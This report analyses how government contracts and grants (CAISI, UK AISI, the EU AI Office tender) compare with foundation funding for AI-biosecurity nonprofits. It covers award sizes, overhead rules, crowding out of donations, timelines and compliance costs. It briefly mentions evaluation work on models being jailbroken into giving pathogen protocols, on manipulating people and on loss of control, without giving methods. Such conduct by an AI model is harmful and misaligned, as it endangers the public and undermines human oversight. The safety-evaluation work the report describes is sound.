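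Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Biology isn't among them, but applicants may propose other topics, and some biosecurity work would fit under safeguards. SecureBio has helped to study "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and a project on jailbreaks that extract pathogen protocols would probably qualify.

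The Challenge Fund is also meant for research that would not happen without its money. A nonprofit that had just lost a foundation grant for a project could meet this test much more easily than one that still had the grant. In principle, that makes the fund better suited to replacing lost money than to adding to a healthy budget, but £200,000 covers only one modest project, and UK AISI normally pays in arrears.

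Before the Challenge Fund, UK AISI ran Systemic AI Safety Grants, for which it chose 20 projects on AI's wider effects on society and on systems such as energy grids and healthcare. The institute's grants page lists no biology grantee under either scheme.

### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can monitor whether they comply, evaluate their models, and ask them to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. It needs technical evidence to do this, and in 2025 it put the work of gathering that evidence out to tender. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a total of €9,080,000, divided into six lots that suppliers could bid for separately. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's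 *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its value is somewhat uncertain. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a procurement adviser who was urging AI safety groups to bid, breaks down the total:

| Lot | Subject | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million |
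| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

These figures add up to the total first announced. By July 2025, the estimate in the European Commission's call for tenders (2025) had risen by €250,000 to €9.33 million. If the whole increase went to Lot 1, that lot would be worth €2.05 million, but it may have gone elsewhere. All of these estimates were made before anyone bid, and the winners' agreed prices could be lower.

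The European Commission's tender text, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets similar tasks for each of the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might occur and what level of risk should trigger concern. It then fits existing public tests into that scheme and builds new ones, which stay private to the Commission. It also writes a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing risk, and regularly briefs the AI Office on new models and incidents. The AI Office can also request red teaming or an uplift study. The scope varies by lot, but €1.8 million is a small budget for this much work, especially if the uplift studies happen in a laboratory. For comparison, Britain paid more than a tenth of that sum for one short trial.

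FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the winning consortium for Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Of the three subcontractors, GovAI, a research nonprofit, will work on threat models, Nemesys Insights will supply expertise on CBRN threats, and Equistamp will do the engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will try to get models to manipulate people.

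SecureBio (2026) has four tasks over the three years:

- It will fit its existing tests into the Commission's framework, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that measures whether a model could help with dangerous virology.
- It will write new evaluations for biological threats that current tests don't cover.
- It will check the quality of evaluations and measure how human experts perform on them, so that a model's score means something.
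- It will build the software needed to run the tests in the same way on each new model.

SecureBio hasn't published its share of the €1.8 million. An equal split among the six organisations would give each €100,000 a year. SecureBio's tasks seem to make up more than a sixth of the work, so it may get more, but even a third would be only €200,000 a year. That could fund a small team of evaluators part-time.

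The adviser who listed the lots had complained that large AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject, because safety groups never applied. Safety groups did apply for Lot 1, at least, and won it. Their bid looks like the kind of partnership the adviser had recommended for small organisations.

### Who sells what

| Buyer | Winner | Type of winner | Sum | Product |
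|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | SecureBio | Foundation-funded nonprofit | $331,800 | One order for biological research and development |
| CAISI | Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science | A contract-research nonprofit and three companies | No orders found | Chemical and biological evaluations, as needed |
| UK AISI | FutureHouse | Nonprofit research organisation | £235,084 | Biology tests for models that use tools |
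| UK AISI | Deloitte | Company | £400,000 | Automated benchmarks |
| UK AISI | Imperial College Projects | University-linked company | £210,281 | Laboratory uplift trial |
| UK AISI | Deloitte | Company | £950,000 | More benchmarks and support for uplift studies |
| UK AISI | SaferAI | Nonprofit | £63,543 | Review of risk assessment methods |
| EU AI Office | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors | Mostly nonprofits | About €1.8 million (estimate) | CBRN risk models, evaluations and briefings |

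SecureBio won a place beside Battelle at CAISI and then won again in Europe, which suggests that foundation-funded nonprofits are missing from the defence agencies' lists of winners partly because they don't apply. This is only partial evidence, because these buyers wanted almost exactly what SecureBio makes, and DARPA usually doesn't.

Every contract pays for evaluating AI models or for methods of judging their risks, so the institutes provide hardly any money for DNA screening, outbreak detection or policy work.

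Even SecureBio's AI team treats government as one customer among several. It tripled its headcount in 2025, and Mueller and Donoughe credit a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving with letting it plan further ahead and hire. The team also received several grants through an industry forum and began licensing its evaluations to AI companies. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies back, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The AI Office will now use that test, so it is paying SecureBio partly to adapt something that private money helped to create. If the private money disappeared, the contract might still cover the adaptation, but somebody else would have to pay for inventing the next test.

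### What could raise demand

CAISI has more models to test than it did when it chose its five suppliers. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. More testing could lead to more orders for SecureBio. But if the suppliers share the $3 million ceiling, CAISI would soon need a larger arrangement to buy much more from them.

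A second source of demand is the White House accord on AI, a set of voluntary pledges from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. The original accord had no dates, and the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

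This could bring in money for AI-biosecurity nonprofits, but the money would come from AI companies, and the amount is unknown. The controls Reuters describes are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could satisfy that part of the accord without knowing any biology. A company with less than a month to hire someone will probably turn to a large audit firm or a group it already works with.

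SecureBio is such a group, since it has assessed several companies' models before release, but its work with developers could also count against it. It has supplied lists of dangerous biological topics and other data that developers used to filter what their models learn. If it then audited those models, it would be checking safeguards it had helped design. A strict rule on auditors' independence might not allow that, so SecureBio might have to choose between advising a company and auditing it.

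Congress could create steadier demand by making outside checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who would do the testing, which is probably what matters most for the nonprofits.

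Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would have required these organisations to be licensed, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026). Under an earlier draft, they would review whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its precautions are adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Such a review would cover cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biology, so a specialist like SecureBio might do better as a subcontractor to a licensed verifier than as a verifier itself. FAR.AI's consortium in Europe is one model for this arrangement.

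Some nonprofits are campaigning for a market of this kind. In September 2026, FAR.AI joined many other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). There are good public reasons to want these requirements, but senators may also notice that FAR.AI sells evaluations and could gain business from the law it supports.

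The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The government would probably still want to buy benchmarks and laboratory trials, which SecureBio could sell to it. But it would also need to hire many people who can judge biological risk. Few people have that expertise, so the government would presumably hire some of them away from the nonprofits. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, a nonprofit that lost its main donor that year would need other money until well into 2028.

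## How much of a lost foundation grant can a government award replace?

The government awards that AI-biosecurity nonprofits have won so far would replace only a small part of a large foundation grant. A federal grant also often leaves part of a project's overhead unpaid, and some award terms stop a nonprofit from using public money for work that a donor already funds.

### How the awards compare in size

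SecureBio offers the clearest comparison because it has received both government and foundation money. Its first CAISI order, for $331,800, was about a tenth of a single $3.43 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for SecureBio's detection programme, the Nucleic Acid Observatory. CAISI couldn't match that grant under the current agreement, which has a $3 million ceiling that SecureBio probably shares with four other suppliers.

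The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant equals about 52 such orders. Much of it pays for running the existing system faster and more often. SecureBio expects most of the gain in speed to come from moving samples more quickly, automating laboratory steps and reorganising its data processing. Its laboratory could already handle more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because of the cost of supplies such as flow cells, the disposable parts in which sequencing takes place. SecureBio will also check whether its methods systematically miss any class of virus, and will pay outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could use.

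An agency that funds research might turn down much of this work. DARPA, for example, excludes evolutionary improvements to existing practice, and better sample transport would probably count as one. SecureBio hopes the project will show governments what a larger system would cost and deliver, so the grant partly pays for evidence that a public buyer would want first. If the money stopped halfway, SecureBio would be seeking a government customer before it had shown that the system was fast enough.

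The CAISI order also paid for different work. NIST bought evaluations of AI models, which SecureBio's AI team produces under its own leadership and budget. The order could not have kept the sequencing machines running, so it is evidence of how small the government's purchases are, but not that one award could replace the other. Even for the AI team, $331,800 might pay only two evaluators for a year.

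Six partner organisations share the EU contract. An equal split, used here only for illustration, would give each about €100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's 2024 general support for SecureBio was worth about $1.3 million a year, roughly ten times as much.

| Award | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, general support | $4 million | Three years | Any part of SecureBio's mission |
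| Open Philanthropy, detection | $3.43 million | Not stated | Sequencing and early-warning research |
| OpenAI Foundation, detection | $17.2 million | One-year plan | Faster and wider outbreak detection |
| CAISI, first order | $331,800 | Placed under a one-year agreement | Evaluation of AI models |
| EU AI Office, Lot 1 | About €1.8 million for six organisations (estimate) | Three years | CBRN risk models and evaluations |
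| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Set for each project | Research that the applicant proposes |

Governments could afford to spend more on AI biosecurity. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports that American universities and nonprofit research institutions spent nearly $115 billion on basic and applied research in 2023, only about 15% of which came directly from foundations and other nonprofits. A federal AI-biosecurity programme that was small by those standards could outspend every donor in the field. But no agency appears to run one, so a nonprofit has to combine awards designed for other purposes.

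The same article covers the reverse case, where foundations try to help scientists who have lost federal money. Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Moore Foundation, says foundations can "fill gaps, not gulfs". One small foundation gave a total of $800,000 to 11 researchers who had lost funding or were waiting for it, an average of about $73,000 each. Several foundations concentrated on early-career scientists because they thought their money would do the most good there. An agency would probably be just as selective about a foundation's former grantees and fund the projects that suited its mission.

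### What a federal grant leaves unpaid

Suppose a nonprofit's screening project has $1 million in direct costs, such as scientists' salaries and laboratory supplies. The project's share of the organisation's rent, accounting and management adds $300,000. A general support grant of $1.3 million would cover both. A federal grant that pays the direct costs plus 15% for indirect costs would bring in $1.15 million, and donors would have to cover the other $150,000. The nonprofit would need about 13 cents of private money for every federal dollar, so if it had lost its only donor, it could win the grant and still run out of cash.

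The 15% rate is the default for newcomers, not a general maximum. Under the federal cost rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an organisation can negotiate a rate that reflects its actual costs, and all federal agencies must accept that rate, with narrow exceptions. An organisation without a negotiated rate may charge up to 15% indefinitely without documents to justify it, and a larger grantee that passes federal grant money down to it can't insist on less. If the nonprofit in the example had negotiated a 30% rate, the government would have paid the full $300,000. The gap therefore mainly affects organisations that are new to federal grants, as most AI-biosecurity nonprofits are.

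The rate also applies only to "modified total direct costs", which exclude equipment and most of any large subaward. If $400,000 of the $1 million went on a sequencing machine, 15% of the remaining $600,000 would be $90,000, and the shortfall would grow to $210,000. Flow cells would probably count as supplies, which the rate does cover, so a detection programme that rents time on other people's machines would lose less than one that buys its own.

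Foreign nonprofits can recover less, because the health department's own rules, also in the eCFR, set a flat 8% rate for indirect costs on grants to foreign organisations that do the work entirely abroad. IBBIS, in Geneva, would receive $80,000 towards the $300,000 in the first example.

A well-priced contract may cover more of a project's true cost than a grant would. Under a fixed-price contract, a nonprofit can include its full overhead in the price, although a cheaper bidder may then win. It can't use the 15% default overhead rate on a cost-reimbursement contract that it signs directly with a federal agency, so it needs to agree on a rate based on its records.

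The gap is wider for a nonprofit that also does advocacy. Federal rules require it to treat lobbying and similar activities as separate work with their own share of rent and administration, so it can't move those costs into the overhead on a research grant. Suppose now that the lost $1.3 million had paid for $800,000 of research, $200,000 of policy work and $300,000 of overhead. A federal grant for the research would bring in $920,000 at the 15% overhead rate, leaving a shortfall of $380,000. Even if the government paid the research team's full share of the overhead, the shortfall would still be $260,000, assuming the teams split overhead in proportion to their direct spending.

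### The fight over a 15% cap

The Trump administration has tried to make 15% the maximum rate for indirect costs. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15%, whatever rate an institution had negotiated. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation then announced their own caps. Courts blocked all four, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), an update from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025.

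The main ruling came on 5 January 2026, when the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against the NIH cap in *Massachusetts v. NIH*, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reported. According to *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), by the law firm Venable, the court found that Congress had prohibited such a cap in the health department's spending laws since 2018 and that the cap conflicted with the department's own cost regulations. The court also rejected the government's argument that the lower court had no power to hear the case. The administration did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling by the deadline, and it dropped its appeals in the other three cases.

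These rulings mostly help universities and contract-research institutes that already have negotiated indirect-cost rates. A small nonprofit on the 15% default rate would have received about the same under the cap, but the rulings preserve its chance to negotiate a higher rate later, including for grants from the Defense Department, which oversees DARPA and DTRA.

The President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would bring back the cap, FABBS reports, but Congress would have to agree. Associations of research institutions want to replace the current system with one that budgets indirect costs more precisely, after a two-year transition. That might bring payments closer to real costs, but it would probably also require more detailed accounts than a small nonprofit keeps.

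In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for nearly all federal grants. The rules would leave negotiated indirect cost rates unchanged because Congress had blocked a 15% cap in its 2026 spending bills, according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, a notice from NAICU, an association of private universities. However, officials choosing between otherwise equal applicants would have to favour the one with the lower indirect rate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. This might help SecureBio when it competes with a university that has a high rate. It would also give SecureBio a reason not to negotiate a rate above 15%, even if 15% didn't cover its indirect costs.

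A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September bars OMB from finishing these rules through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to extend the block, as Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) reported. Two days later, in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), the American Institute of Biological Sciences urged scientists to write to their members of Congress. The 15% default would stay either way, because the proposal doesn't change it.

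### Terms that get in the way of a handover

Even when an award is large enough, its terms may not let it replace a donor's grant. AISI's Challenge Fund supports only research that would not otherwise happen, which keeps public money from paying for work that someone else would have funded. But this rule also makes replacement hard to plan, because a project may not qualify until its foundation has left, and by then its staff may have gone. A donor that offers to keep paying until a government grant arrives could weaken the application. The fund's public guidance doesn't explain how applicants prove that the research would not otherwise happen, but a letter from the departing donor with a firm end date might be enough.

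The British government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025), a template that departments adapt for each scheme, contains further obstacles. UK AISI's own agreements may differ from it, but the template is the best public guide to the terms a grantee should expect.

The template defines "match funding" as third-party money that covers the part of a project's eligible costs that the grant doesn't. A grantee must declare this money before the project starts. To accept more later, it must first tell the department the amount, purpose and source. The department may refuse, in which case it can end the grant and demand repayment. A donor who wanted to top up an underfunded project might therefore need a civil servant's approval first. Most departments would presumably welcome the extra money, but the nonprofit couldn't promise the donor that they would.

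"Duplicate funding" is undeclared money from a third party for the same purpose as the grant. A grantee may not seek or accept it for anything the grant has paid for in full, and a department can refer dishonest cases to the police. Under the template, the grant also can't pay for work that another source fully funds. These rules reasonably prevent a nonprofit from charging two funders for one salary, but they make it difficult to overlap funders. Suppose a foundation's restricted grant pays a database curator until the end of June and a government grant for the same salary starts in April. The nonprofit can't charge the salary to both for those three months, so it would have to delay the government grant or ask the foundation to let it spend the leftover money on something else. If the foundation had given general support instead, the nonprofit could move the money without asking.

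A grantee also can't use the grant to build reserves. Under the template, it must return whatever it hasn't spent or committed at the end of the financial year or the grant, usually within 30 days, unless the department agrees otherwise. Open Philanthropy's $3.43 million for detection included $50,000 that SecureBio could hold for a rapid response if something alarming appeared in its sequencing data. If a British department had advanced that $50,000 on the template's terms and nothing alarming had appeared, SecureBio would have had to return it.

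The template also excludes costs that a departing foundation might have covered. A nonprofit can't charge for depreciation, such as wear on machines it already owns, and can charge for new equipment only when the grant is explicitly for capital spending. It also can't use the grant to pay debts from before the start date without written agreement, so a nonprofit that borrowed to keep its staff between funders would normally have to repay the loan with other money.

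### Would a government award drive other donors away?

Even if only some donors leave, a government award could fail to replace the money they gave, because the remaining donors may respond to it by giving less. Economists call this crowding out. The best-known American estimate comes from *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), which used the tax returns of 8,062 charities from 1985 to 2002. These charities worked on social services such as housing, food and job training, and on average received $787,000 a year in private donations and $905,000 in government grants.

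Comparing government grants directly with private gifts would be misleading, because a hurricane can increase both at once. In these data, that comparison shows almost no effect. Andreoni and Payne therefore used the seniority of each state's members of Congress to predict changes in grants that were unrelated to a charity's appeal to donors. They predicted fundraising from a charity's debts and the cost of its premises, on the theory that charities under financial pressure ask for more money.

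They then estimated that an extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 76 cents. It also led the charity to spend 14 cents less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64, so that cut alone would reduce donations by about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole fall. On this estimate, donations fell because charities asked for less, not because donors pulled back when they learned of the grant. Donors may even have responded to the grant by giving a few cents more. Including the savings on fundraising, a $1,000 grant left a charity about $385 better off.

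The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range from roughly 18 cents to $1.33 per grant dollar. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gives estimates between 55 and 77 cents, but adding environmental charities raises the figure to $1.26. Congressional seniority was also a fairly weak predictor of grants, and charities in states with more senior Democrats unexpectedly received less. The result for fundraising is more consistent, accounting for at least 70% of the fall in every version.

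Studies in other countries, reviewed in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019), disagree about how much a grant adds to a charity's total income. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, private giving fell by nearly the full amount of the grant, and weaker fundraising accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Direct donors gave more, but income from events such as gala dinners dropped. A British study compared charities that won National Lottery grants with similar applicants that just missed out. The winners' total income rose and stayed higher beyond the year of the award, and the evidence that grants attracted other money was strongest for charities with incomes under £1 million.

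The American figure probably doesn't apply to AI biosecurity. It covers government grants but not contracts, so it would exclude SecureBio's CAISI order and the EU contract. The data also combine donations from individuals, companies and foundations, so they don't show how a single large foundation reacts.

The main cause, reduced fundraising, may also be weaker for SecureBio, because it depends on a few large funders whose staff discuss its budget with it, and it has no mass fundraising campaign to cut back. It could still lose some private money, because the senior people who write its foundation proposals would presumably also write its agency bids, and they have limited time.

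A foundation may react more strongly to a government award than most donors do. Andreoni and Payne suggest that many donors don't notice changes in a charity's government grants. A foundation officer reviewing a renewal would notice, and might decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Fineberg told Physics Today that philanthropies have always funded what others don't support. In the same article, Mark Raizen, a physicist who relies mostly on philanthropy, complained that foundations move on once a researcher has proved an idea. A foundation that thinks this way could treat a government award as a reason to stop funding. A nonprofit with one dominant donor could then lose that donor's whole grant, rather than 76 cents for each dollar of government money.

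Government funding may also attract private donations. Andreoni argues that a large early gift or government grant can reassure other donors that a charity is good and that an expensive project will have enough money to succeed. A place on CAISI's list might similarly reassure new donors who don't know a group. SecureBio's private funding grew after it won its CAISI agreement, and the OpenAI Foundation's grant arrived a year later. This is weak evidence that the agreement attracted donors, because the CAISI money was small and went to a different team, and donors had other reasons to worry about AI and biology in 2026.

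If the American charities lost donations mainly because they stopped fundraising, a nonprofit with a new government award could protect its donations by continuing to fundraise. In Britain, it would have to pay for this with private money, because the standard grant terms bar grantees from using a grant to petition for additional funding.

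## How long does the money take to arrive, and what does it cost to qualify?

Judging by the two best-documented awards, a nonprofit can expect to wait six to ten months between a government's first public notice and a firm order or an announced win. The money comes later, because public buyers usually pay after the supplier has done the work. Until then, the nonprofit has to pay its staff from other funds. It may also need new accounting systems, audits and computer security.

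### The CAISI purchase

NIST first advertised CAISI's purchase of chemical and biological evaluations on 2 April 2025, and SecureBio's first order is dated 17 October, about six and a half months later.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | NIST gives early notice, with responses due by 23 April | 0 |
| 22 April | NIST publishes the request for quotations, now due on 9 May | 20 |
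| 29 April to 6 May | NIST answers bidders' questions in three amendments | 27 to 34 |
| 29 May | NIST changes the statement of work in a fourth amendment | 57 |
| 17 June | Quotes are due | 76 |
| 14 August | NIST signs agreements with five suppliers | 134 |
| 17 October | SecureBio receives its first order | 198 |

The process may have started earlier. NIST cites a related notice, CAW-25-0001, whose date doesn't seem to be public. If that notice was an earlier round of market research, the full wait was longer than 198 days.

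Some of the delay came from changes that bidders couldn't have predicted. NIST expected to publish the request about a week after the first notice, but took almost three weeks. It also had to change one of its answers to bidders' questions. The amendment on 29 May probably cost bidders the most. NIST issued it 20 days after quotes were due, and the notice's public history shows no extension in between. The amendment revised both the work NIST wanted and the bidding instructions, so anyone who had met the May deadline presumably had to prepare a second quote.

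NIST meant this to be a quick purchase and used simplified procedures for commercial services, which spare both sides much of the paperwork of a full federal competition. Bidders still took a risk, because NIST asked for quotes before it had its internal cost-efficiency approvals and would not have paid bidders' costs if it had cancelled the purchase.

The August agreements didn't commit any money. SecureBio waited another 64 days for the order that Federal Compass records. That order was only a commitment to pay, so the cash would have come later. The other four suppliers may have spent just as long bidding and earned nothing. A second order to SecureBio should be quicker now that the agreement exists.

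### The EU tender

The European Commission announced its tender in April 2025 but opened bidding later. BABL AI reported on 17 July that the call was open and that proposals were due on 25 August. A group that first heard of the call from that report had 39 days to find partners and write a bid.

On 2 February 2026, FAR.AI announced that its consortium had won, and SecureBio announced its own part the next day. FAR.AI's announcement came more than nine months after the tender was first announced and 161 days after the bidding deadline. Neither announcement gives the date of the decision, the signature or the first payment, so the Commission may have chosen the winners somewhat earlier.

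A small organisation also needs to look like a safe choice. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* says that a group with fewer than 15 staff needs a partner, that one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and that every bidder needs at least one significant past project to cite. These are rules of thumb from a procurement adviser whose company makes its living from helping bidders.

The past-project requirement is hard to meet for a nonprofit that has always relied on philanthropy, although a large foundation-funded project might count. NIST signed SecureBio's CAISI agreement 11 days before the EU deadline, so SecureBio could have cited it as proof that a government had already vetted its work, even though CAISI hadn't yet ordered anything.

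The adviser planned a webinar for 18 August, a week before bids were due, where groups could look for partners. Groups that first met there would have had only days to agree on tasks, prices and a leader.

### The Challenge Fund

UK AISI's timetable for its Challenge Fund is much shorter. AISI planned to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks helping them with a full application, and decide within another four, for a total of about ten weeks at most. Projects would start within two weeks of both sides signing the grant agreement, but signing has no deadline. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported a looser promise of a decision within 12 weeks.

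No public record seems to show when the first projects began, so it is unclear whether the institute kept to this timetable. The official notice from the AI Security Institute (2025) gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, which is probably a placeholder. The fund opened on 5 March 2025 and closed on 1 August, so an applicant whose project did start in April 2026 would have waited at least eight months.

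Demand may have slowed the fund down. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports more than a hundred applications in the first three months. That is at least four for every maximum-size grant the fund could afford.

The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, gives a rough idea of how long the institute takes to choose grantees. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, according to ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* named the first grantees about five months later. That scheme was larger, with £27 million and several outside funders to coordinate, so the Challenge Fund may well have been quicker.

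### The four American agencies

DARPA, IARPA, BARDA and DTRA don't appear to publish how long their biological awards take. Federal buyers record when they advertise and sign larger contracts, so someone could calculate an average from those dates. But the average would leave out grants, which make up most of the awards in DTRA's call for fundamental research.

DARPA allowed 85 days between posting the call for its Protean programme and the deadline for full proposals, and reviewers could start assessing those proposals only after the deadline. The winning bidders for IARPA's Fun GCAT programme waited at least five months after bidding for it to start.

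With an open call, a nonprofit may not have to wait for a new competition. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fundamental Research to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction (C-WMD)* (2024) is a ten-year call, so a nonprofit that loses a donor in 2027 could approach the agency immediately. But the agency had amended the call three times by January 2026, so an applicant needs to check that it still covers their topic.

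### Faster routes

A direct award, which a government makes without a competition, has no bidding period. DSIT, UK AISI's parent ministry, signed its contract with SaferAI on 2 October 2025 and published the award notice the same day, so the public record doesn't show how long the two sides had been talking.

Dates are available for a larger award, which DSIT made to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to run the next edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by the British government. On 23 April 2025, DSIT published its intention to make a direct award in *International Resource* (2025). It announced the £720,000 award on 19 May and could sign from 2 June, 40 days after the first notice. Mila had already delivered two editions, so DSIT was familiar with its work.

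Few nonprofits can count on a direct award. A ministry has to justify skipping the competition, usually by arguing, as DSIT did for SaferAI, that no one else could do the job. SecureBio might be able to make that case for a test that only it has built, but a policy institute with several rivals probably couldn't.

In the United States, other transactions can shorten the negotiation, but the bidder still has to wait for the agency to choose a winner. DARPA's 30-day fast route, for example, starts only after the bidder has written an abstract and a full proposal and reviewers have read them. If that took four months, the whole process would take five.

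An other transaction can also reduce the cost of qualifying. If the agency pays a fixed sum at each milestone, it has less need to audit the nonprofit's timesheets and overhead. However, a late experiment can delay payment for all the work done since the last milestone.

### What a first-time recipient has to set up

A nonprofit that has been funded by donations usually has accounts detailed enough for donors and the tax authorities. Federal agencies want more detail, and how much more depends on the award.

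| Requirement | When it applies | What the nonprofit does |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nearly all direct federal awards | Registers on SAM.gov, the government's free award website, gets an identification number and renews the registration every year |
| Cost accounting | Grants and cost-reimbursement contracts | Tracks each award's direct costs separately from shared costs and from costs the government won't pay |
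| Timekeeping | Whenever the government pays salaries at cost | Keeps records of the work staff actually did, including on projects that donors fund |
| Federal audit | $1 million or more of federal spending in a year, not usually counting fixed-price contracts | Hires an outside auditor to check its controls and its compliance with award terms |
| Cybersecurity | Defence contracts that involve controlled unclassified information | Meets 110 security requirements and, for many contracts, passes an outside assessment |

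Some defence work also requires a security clearance for the organisation's premises.

Registration is free but takes staff time. It can take several weeks if the organisation's legal name or address doesn't match official records, so a nonprofit should register before it finds an award it wants. APEX Accelerators, a government-backed network of advisers, gives free help with contracting, but it is meant for small businesses, so a nonprofit may not qualify.

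Timekeeping is probably the biggest change for staff. A scientist who splits her week between a federal project and a donor's project can't charge half her salary to each just because it was budgeted that way. Her time records have to reflect the work she did, and her manager has to correct the charges if the split changes. A small research group may find this irritating, but the agency has good reason to check that it is paying only for work on its own project.

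SecureBio's $331,800 order is well below the threshold for a federal audit. A nonprofit that replaced a large foundation grant with federal grants would probably exceed that threshold, so it would have to undergo the audit while it was still adjusting to its new funder.

The best cost figure is for cybersecurity. The Defense Department began phasing in its cybersecurity certification scheme in November 2025. When it wrote the rules, it estimated that a small organisation would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside assessment and yearly confirmations, excluding the cost of securing its computers. That is about 5% of a $2 million DARPA contract, but almost a third of a contract the size of SecureBio's CAISI order. The scheme covers contracts and not grants, which is another reason for a small nonprofit to try DTRA's research grants first.

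No AI-biosecurity nonprofit seems to have published what it spent on becoming a government supplier. If one hired a contracts manager at a total cost of $120,000 a year, that would equal 36% of SecureBio's first order. The cost would be easier to justify for a group that planned to win several awards, because the same manager could handle them. Subcontractors can leave some of this work to the prime contractor, but a defence prime has to pass the cybersecurity rules down to any partner that handles protected information.

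British grants impose similar burdens. Under the government's standard template, the *Model Grant Funding Agreement*, a grantee must provide independent assurance each year that it spent the money on the agreed activities, and must answer some requests for financial documents within five working days. Officials may visit its premises with or without notice. An optional clause requires a separate bank account for the grant. A nonprofit with a full-time finance officer could meet these requirements, but one whose director also keeps the books would struggle.

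### Paying for the work before the money comes

The Challenge Fund originally paid grantees only when they had finished their projects. After hearing from applicants, the AI Security Institute switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease the pressure on smaller organisations. A grantee now does a month's work, claims the cost and waits for repayment.

Suppose a nonprofit wins £200,000 and spends it evenly over ten months, at £20,000 a month. It claims at the end of each month, the institute takes two weeks to approve the claim, and the money arrives 30 days after that. The first payment comes on day 74, by which time the nonprofit has spent about £49,000.

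| Point in the project | Spent so far | Received so far | Covered from other funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30, first claim | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| Day 74, just before the first payment | £49,000 | £0 | £49,000 |
| Day 74, just after it | £49,000 | £20,000 | £29,000 |
| Day 300, work ends | £200,000 | £160,000 | £40,000 |
| Day 344, last payment | £200,000 | £200,000 | £0 |

Even after the first payment arrives, the nonprofit keeps spending while it waits for the next one, so the shortfall it has to cover varies between about £29,000 and £49,000 for almost the whole project. It therefore needs about a quarter of the grant in the bank before it starts. This is still far better than the original arrangement, under which it would have had to cover the full £200,000.

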